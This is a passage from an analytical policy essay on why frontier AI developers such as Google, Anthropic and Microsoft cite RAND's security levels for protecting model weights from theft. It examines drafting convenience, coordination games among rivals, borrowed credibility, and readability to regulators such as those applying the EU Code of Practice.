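These templates allow a rough test of whether developers adopted RAND's levels to save drafting effort. Since 2025, a developer has been able to commit to RAND's SL3 goal by pasting in a sentence. If drafting had been the main obstacle, more companies should have done so. But OpenAI wrote its governance framework for the same EU and California rules in 2026 and left RAND's levels out. Microsoft revised its framework after those rules appeared and credited RAND's scale without choosing a level. The test is limited, since some of the twelve developers may have revised their policies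 in 2026, and smaller companies outside the group may have used the templates. But nothing so far suggests that ready-made text led many large developers to adopt the levels. The 2025 draft policies for the EU's Code also came too late to explain Google's switch in February of that year.

### Merit or convenience

Another plausible explanation is that Google and Anthropic chose RAND's scale because it is good. RAND generally included an attack vector only if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. It also disregarded experts' scores that contradicted known attacks. A single company would struggle to gather as much evidence, particularly about what intelligence agencies can do.

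The evidence is weakest for the higher levels, where RAND's experts disagreed about which measures would work. But this matters less to a company that adopts only RAND's security goals. Google can aim to keep out ordinary state operations, as SL4 requires, without accepting RAND's view of which measures are needed.

Google could have called the scale the "most useful reference" because of its merit or its convenience, since a scale can be useful because it is accurate or because it is ready to use. These two motives would lead to more clearly different behaviour. A company that chose the scale on merit would modify it where it fitted badly, despite the extra work, and replace it if a better one appeared. It would probably also check its defences against RAND's measures. A company that wanted to save time would use the scale unchanged and have little reason to read the appendices.

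By these standards, Google seems more likely to have chosen RAND's scale on merit, or for some other benefit that justified the trouble. It discarded a finished scale, and later wrote Level 2+ when rounding to SL2 or SL3 would have been easier. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Level 2+ also let Google avoid promising SL3. Microsoft's borrowing from RAND's summary looks more like convenience. Anthropic could have had either reason, since it needed a description of stronger security and RAND's SL4 was suitable and available.

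Internal documents would be better evidence on this question than published policies. A memo comparing RAND's scale with ISA/IEC 62443, or a review of the company's defences against the SL3 measures completed before it published its policy, would suggest that the company had considered the scale's merits. It would also help to know whether security engineers or policy staff first proposed citing RAND.

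### Why saving on drafting does not raise security spending

A company saves effort by citing RAND's scale instead of drafting its own, however secure it is. This saving gives it a reason to change how it describes its protection, but not to buy more.

A company that cites RAND's scale only to save effort has a reason to avoid levels that would require new work. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing and defending its own scale would cost the company $300,000 in staff time, while citing RAND's and tolerating the poor fit would cost $100,000. Citing saves $200,000, but if meeting the cited level also required $5 million of new security, the company would do better to write an easier scale. It will therefore cite a level it already meets, or one that becomes binding only in the distant future or under conditions it can avoid. Many companies could find a level they partly meet, since experts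 told RAND that many organisations had already put many of the measures in its scale in place, especially at the lower levels.

A company can also cite SL3 in its policy without submitting to outside enforcement. RAND has since described three ways to hold developers to security standards: government enforcement for high-risk models, government authorisation of developers for federal use, and certification by an industry consortium.

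Citing RAND's report could still indirectly lead a developer to spend more on security. RAND hoped its lists of measures would help security teams see which goals they had already addressed and where they fell short, and a team that consults the report in order to cite it might find a gap worth fixing. But that depends on someone reading the measures, and a policy writer who needs only a level number or a few phrases from the summary can find those without doing so.

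## A shared scale as a focal point for coordination

A company that cites RAND's levels to coordinate with its rivals may gain a reason to spend more on security, whereas one that cites them only to save drafting effort does not. Strong security costs money and slows research, so a developer may pay for it only if it expects its rivals to do the same. A scale they all recognise could help it form that expectation.

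### Schelling's focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. He asked 42 people, who knew they would win only if a partner made the same call, to call heads or tails. Thirty-six chose heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had no way to arrange the meeting. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone picked noon. Heads is no better than tails, and noon is no better than one o'clock, but these answers stand out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Schelling called such answers focal points.

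Thomas Schelling thought a sharp limit made a better focal point than a matter of degree. In the Second World War, the main powers kept poison gas off the battlefield in Europe largely without negotiating over it. Everyone could understand "no gas", whereas a rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Security is also a matter of degree, and RAND describes its classes of attacker as points on a continuum, but numbering them gives developers five distinct levels to agree on. A developer can ask its rivals for SL4 and expect them to know roughly which attackers they should defend against, which it couldn't do by asking for "better security".

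An outsider's suggestion can become a focal point even if the outsider has no authority. Schelling's example was the white line down the middle of a road. Drivers keep to their own side of it even if the painter put it slightly off centre, because there is no other line to follow. RAND doesn't sell AI models, so a developer can adopt its scale without conceding anything to a competitor.

### A game between two developers

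Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each must choose between strong and lax security without knowing what the other will do. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for one developer, counting both its profits and the danger from theft.

| | Rival secures | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer secures | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is lax | 3 | 2 |

If both developers secure their weights, each pays for security, but theft becomes unlikely and each gets a payoff of 4. If only one does, it gets 0, because it has spent the money and lost ground in the race while a thief can still take the rival's model, and the rival gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2.

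Let *p* be the chance that the rival secures. The developer can then expect:

*from securing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p*

*from being lax: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2*

Securing is at least as good as laxity for a developer only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so *p*, its confidence that the other will secure, must be at least two thirds. This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to secure if it is confident enough that the other will too. At 50% confidence, securing is worth 2 and laxity 2.5, so both developers may choose laxity and get 2 each, even though both would prefer to secure and get 4.

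A focal point can help by raising *p*. If both developers know that everyone in the industry has SL4 in mind, each may become more confident that the other will aim for it. An increase from 50% to 70% would be just enough to make securing the better choice, since it would then be worth 2.8 and laxity 2.7.

Now suppose that a developer gets 5, not 3, for being lax while its rival secures, perhaps because the race is so close that a few months' lead is worth more than protection from theft. Being lax is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a focal point can't solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will secure does better by being lax, with 5 against 4.

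Between these two cases, the confidence a developer needs rises with the reward for being the only one to cut corners, from 67% when the reward is 3 to 80% at 3.5 and 100% at 4. Having more rivals also raises the confidence it needs in each one. If one lax company spoils the benefit for everyone and the companies choose independently, a developer with five rivals needs to be about 92% confident in each to be two-thirds confident in all five.

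Developers don't need to coordinate on security that is cheap. If securing alone were worth more than 2, a developer would choose to secure regardless of its rival's choice. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy that it had been able to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place unilaterally and at reasonable cost, but that this might not hold for higher levels. It added that some of the protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. If coordination explains any of the developers' use of RAND's terms, it should therefore do so mainly at the more expensive levels of the scale.

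### Google's caveat

In its framework, Google writes that its recommended security levels for misuse will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", and it makes the same caveat about its levels for AI research. It repeats the point specifically for level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt.

A simple calculation supports most of this claim. A thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one copy, and any equally capable developer's model will do. Suppose that six developers have such models, and that over some period a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a model from each developer with lax security and a 5% chance from each developer with strong security. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each attempt as independent.

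| Developers that secure their weights | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One | 97% |
| Three | 89% |
| Five | 61% |
| All six | 26% |

The first developer to secure its weights lowers the danger by about one percentage point, and the last lowers it by 35. So Google is right that acting alone does little for the public when several companies have similar models. But a company that secures its weights also protects its own investment, whatever its rivals do. And if one developer is well ahead, its security matters a great deal on its own, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere.

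### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy by listing its own plans in one column of a table and its recommendations to the industry in the next. The rows below are the ones about theft.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
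| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Fund ambitious research into security, and use AI to search records of its own development work for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

Anthropic uses its own term, ASL-3, for the security it commits to unilaterally, and RAND's term for the stronger security it recommends to the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy called what is now "RAND SL4" the "ASL-4 security standard". Anthropic switched to RAND's term in the same revision in which it stopped promising that protection unilaterally and began recommending it to the industry. This is the best textual evidence that coordination influenced its choice of words, since a competitor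 would be unlikely to adopt a standard named after Anthropic's own safety levels. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic had less need to define the standard itself once it no longer had to meet it.

Anthropic attributes the split to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on all developers, and if one paused to improve its protections while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

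Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 depends on which actors join a credible safety regime. A developer should be able to withstand the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but developers inside it need not treat one another as threats. If a powerful state joined, the required level could in principle fall. RAND's levels rank attackers by their resources, and Anthropic has in effect added the condition that they be outside the regime.

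Google and Anthropic both recommend level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, although they define that ability differently. The two companies may therefore share a focal point for the most extreme case, but they have not settled on one for other cases. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, while Anthropic's threshold for SL4 includes a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A model could plausibly reach Google's level 3 and Anthropic's SL4 at about the same time. For biological weapons, Google's only recommendation is level 2+, and it has no separate threshold for models that replace top experts.

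### Is this a problem that companies can solve?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. His personal account weighs against coordination as the main motive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem or see better coordination of that kind as a key goal of these policies. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning.

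In the game, such a company would get 5 for being the only lax one, even if its rival would get only 3 for doing the same. It would therefore always be lax. Its rival, knowing this, would be lax too, because it would get 2 instead of 0, so one company of this kind is enough to make a focal point useless.

Karnofsky also suggests why developers may gain so much from lax security. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, a developer that met that standard would lose far more than the price of the equipment, and a lax rival would gain a competitive advantage.

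Karnofsky's view is compatible with the policy's talk of collective action, because companies can share a problem that they cannot solve by agreeing among themselves. He wanted Anthropic to be able to ask governments to enforce the industry recommendations. The policy states that the best way to implement these recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. The reference to SL4 may therefore be aimed at governments as much as at competitors.

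In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund agree that the collective action problem is real and largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do alone to a promise it would probably have broken. But they point out that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be pushing harder for regulation, and they worry that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

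Williams and Freund also point out that the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not do the same. Now it begins with a lower level and will raise it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both promises are conditional, but they can lead to different results. Two companies that start high and watch each other can stay there, but if both start low and wait for the other to move, they can stay low indefinitely without breaking their promises.

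### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several developers have written conditions about their competitors into their policies. OpenAI's condition is in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting, so the condition may change.

| Developer | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models | It may judge that security adequate, even below the recommended level |
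| Google | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | It may lower the recommended level |
| OpenAI | It confirms that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own, if this adds little risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its models if necessary |
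| Anthropic | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It will make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps its lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

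Google's clauses mostly lower security. Suppose Google's recommended level for a model is 4, and three rivals protect similar models at levels 4, 3 and 2. Google does not specify which rival it has to match, so on a generous reading level 2 would be enough. This is partly reasonable, because expensive security achieves little when a thief can steal an equivalent model from someone else. But if every developer reasoned this way, each would have a good argument for not raising its security first, and the industry would never reach the bottom row of the theft table, even though the final step to that row brings nearly half of the total benefit.

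OpenAI's clause also allows the company to lower its security, but only to a level above the rival's. That prevents OpenAI from becoming the weakest of the group, though several companies with the same clause could still lower their security almost to a careless competitor's level.

Anthropic's clauses can only raise security, because its ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum. The promise to match strong competitors is demanding but hard to trigger. It applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, has strong protections. The promise about better safeguards needs only one competitor to set a good example, so it is more likely to matter in practice, and GovAI welcomes it as support for a "race to the top". However, it covers only improvements that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and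 it doesn't require Anthropic to hold back a model. It might spread a clever access control through the industry, but it is less likely to get any developer to SL4.

Karnofsky expects Anthropic's clauses to have little effect in either direction. He describes them as a way to signal intentions and thinks solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. But he believes they could help prevent a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies behaved like Anthropic and offered evidence of what they had done.

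### Rivals cannot see each other's security

In the assurance game, a developer needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival is secure, but the rival has no easy way to prove this even if it wants to. It can publish a security level, but a careless company can publish the same one. Publishing the details of its defences would help thieves. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because a competent spy may steal a model without anyone noticing. Each developer can therefore reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners, and should not be reassured by finding "SL4" in their policies.

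Suppose a developer is 50% confident that its rival is secure. If secure and lax companies are equally likely to cite SL4, a citation should leave that confidence at 50%. To reach two thirds, the developer needs evidence that a secure company is at least twice as likely to produce as a lax one.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it expects, in many cases, to lack the information to tell whether its clauses about competitors apply. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, and hard even to know how capable those models are while competitors are still training them or using them internally.

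Google adopted RAND's goals without its benchmarks, which makes coordination harder because rivals can check concrete measures more easily than goals. A company that cited RAND mainly to reassure its competitors would have done better to cite the measures. This counts against coordination as Google's main reason, or at least suggests that Google had not worked out how coordination would function.

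### Auditors as a source of assurance

The best reply is that rivals don't need to see each other's defences if an assessor they all trust can. The assessor could confirm that each developer had reached a given level without revealing how. Suppose the assessor passes 90% of secure companies and 20% of lax ones. A pass would raise a rival's confidence that a company is secure from 50% to 82%, above the two-thirds threshold. If the assessor passed half of the lax companies, a pass would raise it only to 64%, which is not enough.

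A shared scale becomes much more useful once there is an assessor. If each company defined strong security for itself, a pass at one would mean something different from a pass at another. Common levels cannot create trust by themselves, but with them the assessor could publish a single comparable number for each company and keep the rest of the assessment confidential.

Developers have begun to accept outside audits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House that includes independent audits and review by a board-level committee. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. But according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire external auditors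 by December 31, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

These audits may not provide the kind of assurance the game requires. The principles Duball describes are mostly about controlling what models do, such as preventing them from hacking into other systems, and an auditor could assess that thoroughly without checking whether a foreign intelligence agency could copy the weights. Rivals would also need to see the results, or at least a summary.

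Developers' policies differ in how much outside review they promise. Anthropic's risk reports cover security, and it will commission an outside review of a report on highly capable models if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. Google promises less. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, criticises the company for not specifying when it would involve outside experts or what it would show them. If only Anthropic opened itself to inspection, it would reassure its rivals without learning anything about them.

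An audit alone doesn't resolve a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that knows its rival is secure still does better by being lax. But audits can help if the developers face the same choice every year. Suppose a developer gets 4 a year while both stay secure. If it lapses, it gets 5 for one year and then 2 a year, because its rival sees the lapse and stops securing too. The developer gains nothing by lapsing if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. Clauses that let a company respond to its rivals could then discourage cheating, if someone detects it in time. They would do little to restrain a company that expected a year's lead to decide the race.

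Governments could also change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for any lax developer would turn the dilemma back into an assurance game, in which a developer does better by securing once it is 50% confident that others will too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both collective action by developers and government measures to shift incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. But OpenAI has kept RAND's levels out of its own governance framework, so an interest in coordination doesn't necessarily lead a developer to adopt RAND's scale.

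## Borrowing credibility from RAND

The public, the press and most politicians can't inspect a developer's defences any better than its rivals can, but they can form an opinion of RAND. A company that describes its security in RAND's terms may hope that people who trust RAND will extend some of that trust to the company.

### Legitimacy and RAND's reputation

The company would gain legitimacy, which the sociologist Mark Suchman defined in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it. He distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interests, as when a bank approves of an AI supplier because a theft would hurt the bank too. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from the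 organisation being easy to understand, or so familiar that nobody thinks to question it.

RAND's name should help most with the moral form, because a developer that uses RAND's security scale accepts levels it did not set. If it wrote its own scale, it could set the levels to match its existing defences, and a suspicious reader might assume that it had.

RAND also has a reputation that no AI company's policy team can match. It has worked on American national security since it was founded just after the Second World War. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, after his first year in the job, reported that RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of over $350 million. RAND is a nonprofit and doesn't sell AI models. For the weights report, it interviewed six information security specialists from the government's national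 security staff. Two named reviewers criticised the draft, one from RAND itself and one from the Center for New American Security, another think tank.

All of this is a reason to trust the scale, but not to trust a company that cites it, unless somebody has used the scale to measure that company.

### Who paid for the report

RAND's reputation for independence depends partly on its funding. RAND says "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the weights report, but doesn't name the supporters. RAND commits in its integrity policy to disclosing the source of funding for published research, and crediting unnamed supporters is about the least informative way to do that.

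One large supporter of RAND's work on AI in that period was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, partly for a research fund on emerging technology and security. It gave another $10.5 million in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Both gifts were for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Together they were less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue, but presumably a much larger share of its spending on AI. Three later gifts, of $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy (2024), $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $2.5 million recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), bring the total to at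 least $27 million. It is unclear from RAND's wording whether any of this money paid for the weights report.

Open Philanthropy has views on AI policy, and its main funder, Moskovitz, had a financial interest in the industry. A Politico investigation, reported in Fortune (2023), found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.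 Other critics object to the funders' pessimism. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune (2025) that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that so much of its work focused on technology and science because they had drastically improved human well-being.

In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, accused RAND of playing an outsized role in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and listed RAND's financial and personal ties to AI companies. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the order, while a spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

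None of these critics shows that a donor influenced the security levels, and it isn't obvious what a biased donor would have wanted. Someone worried about AI risk might like a strict scale, and an investor in Anthropic might like one that rivals would find expensive, though probably not one whose top level Anthropic can't reach either. The Washington Examiner also fairly points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Still, the controversy affects how much credibility RAND can lend, because a reader who shares Cruz's view will think no better of a company for citing RAND and may think worse of it.

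### When a security claim is informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) studied how employers judge applicants whose ability they can't observe. Education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. If everyone could get the same degree with the same effort, employers would learn nothing from it.

Writing "SL3" in a policy costs a careless company no more than a secure one. The difference has to come later, from the risk that someone will expose the careless company. Suppose that a company with weak security gains *B* by claiming a level it hasn't reached. With probability *q*, someone exposes the claim and the company loses *L*, perhaps because customers leave. Its expected gain from the false claim is:

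*B − qL*

Weak companies will avoid making the claim only if *qL* exceeds *B*. Otherwise they will make the same claim as strong companies, and readers can't use it to tell the two apart.

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 100, the break-even point is a 10% chance of exposure. The table shows what happens on either side of it. The last column gives the most the company would spend on security to make its claim true, assuming nobody wrongly accuses a secure company.

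| Chance of exposure (*q*) | Expected gain from a false claim | Loss needed to deter it | Most it would spend to make the claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | More than 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | More than 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | More than 200 | 5 |
| 1% | 9 | More than 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | More than 10,000 | 0.1 |

As *q* nears zero, a false claim becomes worth almost the full 10, and the company has almost no reason to pay for real security. Very large penalties could in theory offset this, but at a 0.1% chance of exposure, the loss would have to be more than a thousand times the gain. Legal penalties for false claims raise *L*, but they also depend on somebody discovering the truth.

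The gain wouldn't stay at 10 either. Once readers notice that every company claims the same level, they should stop rewarding the claim, and the secure companies will lose the benefit too.

Exposure must also be accurate. If critics wrongly accuse secure companies with probability *e*, a secure company will make the claim only if *eL* is less than *B*. With the same figures, critics would have to catch more than 10% of weak companies while wrongly accusing fewer than 10% of secure ones.

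### Outside ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale. The reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below it. The sources for the ratings were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

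So outsiders sometimes rate a developer's security, and *q* is probably above zero. But as Faisal notes, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If RAND did lack that access, its ratings could be too high or too low, and readers without the means to judge the company's security can't easily judge its objection either.

The reviews did not show that either company had made a false claim about RAND's levels, because Anthropic only recommends a level to the industry and OpenAI's governance framework doesn't use the levels. Anthropic had already said in an August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws.

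Microsoft and Magic cite RAND without choosing a level, so they are almost as hard to prove wrong. Google comes closest to a testable claim, because it ties further development of a model to its recommended levels. But it can also judge the model's security adequate for other reasons, and even an unwise recommendation can't be shown to be false. For most of what these companies have written about RAND's levels, *q* is therefore close to zero, and the wish for credibility gives them little reason to spend more.

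### Strict and lenient certifiers

Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006) may help explain why companies that want credibility would turn to a source as demanding as RAND. It models the choice of a certifier as a three-stage game. The owner of a product or idea picks a certifier. The certifier studies the product or idea and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades users more.

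Suppose a strict certifier approves 40% of applicants and a lenient one approves 90%. For a company that customers distrust, strict approval might be worth 50 and lenient approval only 10. It can expect 20 from the strict certifier and 9 from the lenient one, so it should choose the strict one. A company that customers already like benefits more from lenient approval than the distrusted company does. If strict approval is worth 60 to it and lenient approval 40, it can expect 24 from the strict certifier and 36 from the lenient one, so it should choose the lenient one. This is consistent with Lerner and Tirole's result that owners with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users.

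But RAND doesn't certify developers or examine them before they cite its scale, so it has no endorsement to withhold. Even the reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic were ratings, not certifications. A strict certifier's approval is persuasive because the certifier could have refused it, whereas a company can associate itself with RAND without risking rejection. RAND also can't demand changes in return for the use of its name, and in the model, that demand could force a company to improve its security.

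The company also decides how strictly to apply RAND's scale. It can choose the level, and it can adopt RAND's goals without the benchmarks, as Google does. Because each developer assesses its own compliance, even a strict scale can be applied leniently.

OpenAI's choice looks better in this light, because the auditors behind ISO 27001 and SOC 2 can withhold a certificate or report a failing. In the model's terms, OpenAI picked a real certifier, though its test is less relevant than the one Google picked, which has no certifier.

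### Where developers put RAND's name

If developers cited RAND mainly for its reputation, they should display its name where many people will see it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 announcement of its new security levels didn't mention RAND. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the next version of the framework, and Google updated the post in April 2026 for the version that added Level 2+. The post doesn't mention RAND either, but this omission is weaker evidence because the post doesn't discuss the security levels.

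Google added a level of its own, Level 2+, which counts against this explanation. Much of an outside scale's credibility comes from the company being unable to change the levels, so Google gave up some of that credibility by adding one.

In the main text of its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" to explain why it might be unable to provide the strongest protections by itself. A company that says this about a safeguard can sound as if it is making excuses, so RAND's reputation made the claim easier to believe and supported Anthropic's decision to promise less.

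However, the RAND quotation is about SL5, whereas the security standard that Anthropic stopped promising to meet unilaterally was closer to SL4. Anthropic cited SL5 only to illustrate the scale of the challenge, but a reader could easily think that RAND had called the abandoned standard impossible.

Developers may care less about the general public than about security specialists, officials and safety researchers, who read frameworks closely, including the footnotes, and are most likely to know the RAND report. The lack of publicity therefore suggests that developers weren't trying to impress the public, but they may still have wanted to impress these readers. Microsoft's decision to name RAND in its 2026 framework is consistent with that aim. However, these readers are also the most likely to notice that nobody has checked the company against the scale.

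### Which developers need the credibility

Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that the companies whose audiences doubt them most should be keenest to use a strict source. There is no good ranking of how much people trust each developer's security, so any comparison is rough. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver are less widely known than the technology giants and have more to gain from a famous name, but only Magic cites the RAND report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already sell security products or cloud services to large organisations, and two of the three cite it. If anything, this is the opposite of what the model predicts, but seven companies are too few to establish a pattern.

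OpenAI's certificates already reassure business customers, so it may gain less from citing RAND's levels than a leading developer with valuable weights would seem to. Citing a level would also lead people to ask whether OpenAI had reached it, which could be awkward for a company at or just below SL3. If OpenAI left out the levels to avoid that comparison, it didn't work, because the reviewers rated it on RAND's scale anyway. When developers keep their own terms, journalists and former officials may translate them into RAND's.

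Meta has less use for the label because it has published the weights of many of its models. For those it keeps private, citing SL4 would draw attention to how heavily Meta qualifies its own promise to protect them.

RAND's political reputation may also have discouraged some companies from citing it more prominently. Cruz's letter named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with ties to RAND, and doing so could have given such critics another example of those ties. This is speculation, and OpenAI's certificates and Meta's open models are simpler explanations.

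## Making security claims readable to regulators

Unlike most readers of a security claim, a regulator can demand evidence and impose penalties. It also has to compare claims from several companies, which is difficult if each describes its security in its own terms. A developer might therefore cite RAND's levels to make its claims easier for an outside authority to read, compare and check.

### Standard units

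The political scientist James C. Scott popularized this sense of the word in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that governments struggle to tax or administer what they can't measure, so they replace local arrangements with standard ones, such as permanent surnames, land registers and uniform weights. In 18th-century France, the *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. An official could not compare figures from the two places without knowing both measures.

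AI security has a similar problem, since level 2 on G42's scale is far more demanding than RAND's SL2. An official who treated the two levels as equivalent when comparing companies that use different scales would badly misjudge one of them.

A common scale is most useful when there are many things to compare, and so far there are few frontier developers. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. A competent official can read 15 policies in full. But the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the law's computing-power threshold within a few years, and a common scale would then save much more work.

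Governments imposed most of the categories that Scott described, but companies can also propose categories before a government has chosen any, hoping that lawmakers will adopt them. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that voluntary policies had helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU, and that it had meant its own policy to encourage such rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, found that the stricter state bills on AI had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Publishing first seems to have worked for safety frameworks in general, though RAND's levels have had less success.

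### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its security meets RAND's SL3. To act on that, an official would have to:

1. work out which attackers the company expects to stop, in this case crime syndicates and insiders
2. judge whether that is enough, given what the model can do
3. compare the answer with those of other developers
4. ask for evidence, such as a list of measures or an auditor's report
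5. find out whether the defences work, for instance by having experts attack them
6. order improvements or impose a penalty if they don't

RAND's scale speeds up the first three steps. It helps with the fourth if the company also uses RAND's benchmarks, because the official then has a list of measures to ask about. The last two steps depend on access, skilled staff and legal powers.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four things a regime needs: a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes that were weak in any of these had less compliance and more frequent security gaps. A shared scale mainly helps with the requirements, so on this evidence it would achieve little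 without the other three.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories of its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires each company to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, plus any other attackers the company expects, and must take account of what the company's models can do. The company must put suitable measures in place to meet the goal. An appendix lists many, including a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A company may replace a listed measure with another that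 achieves the same objective. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

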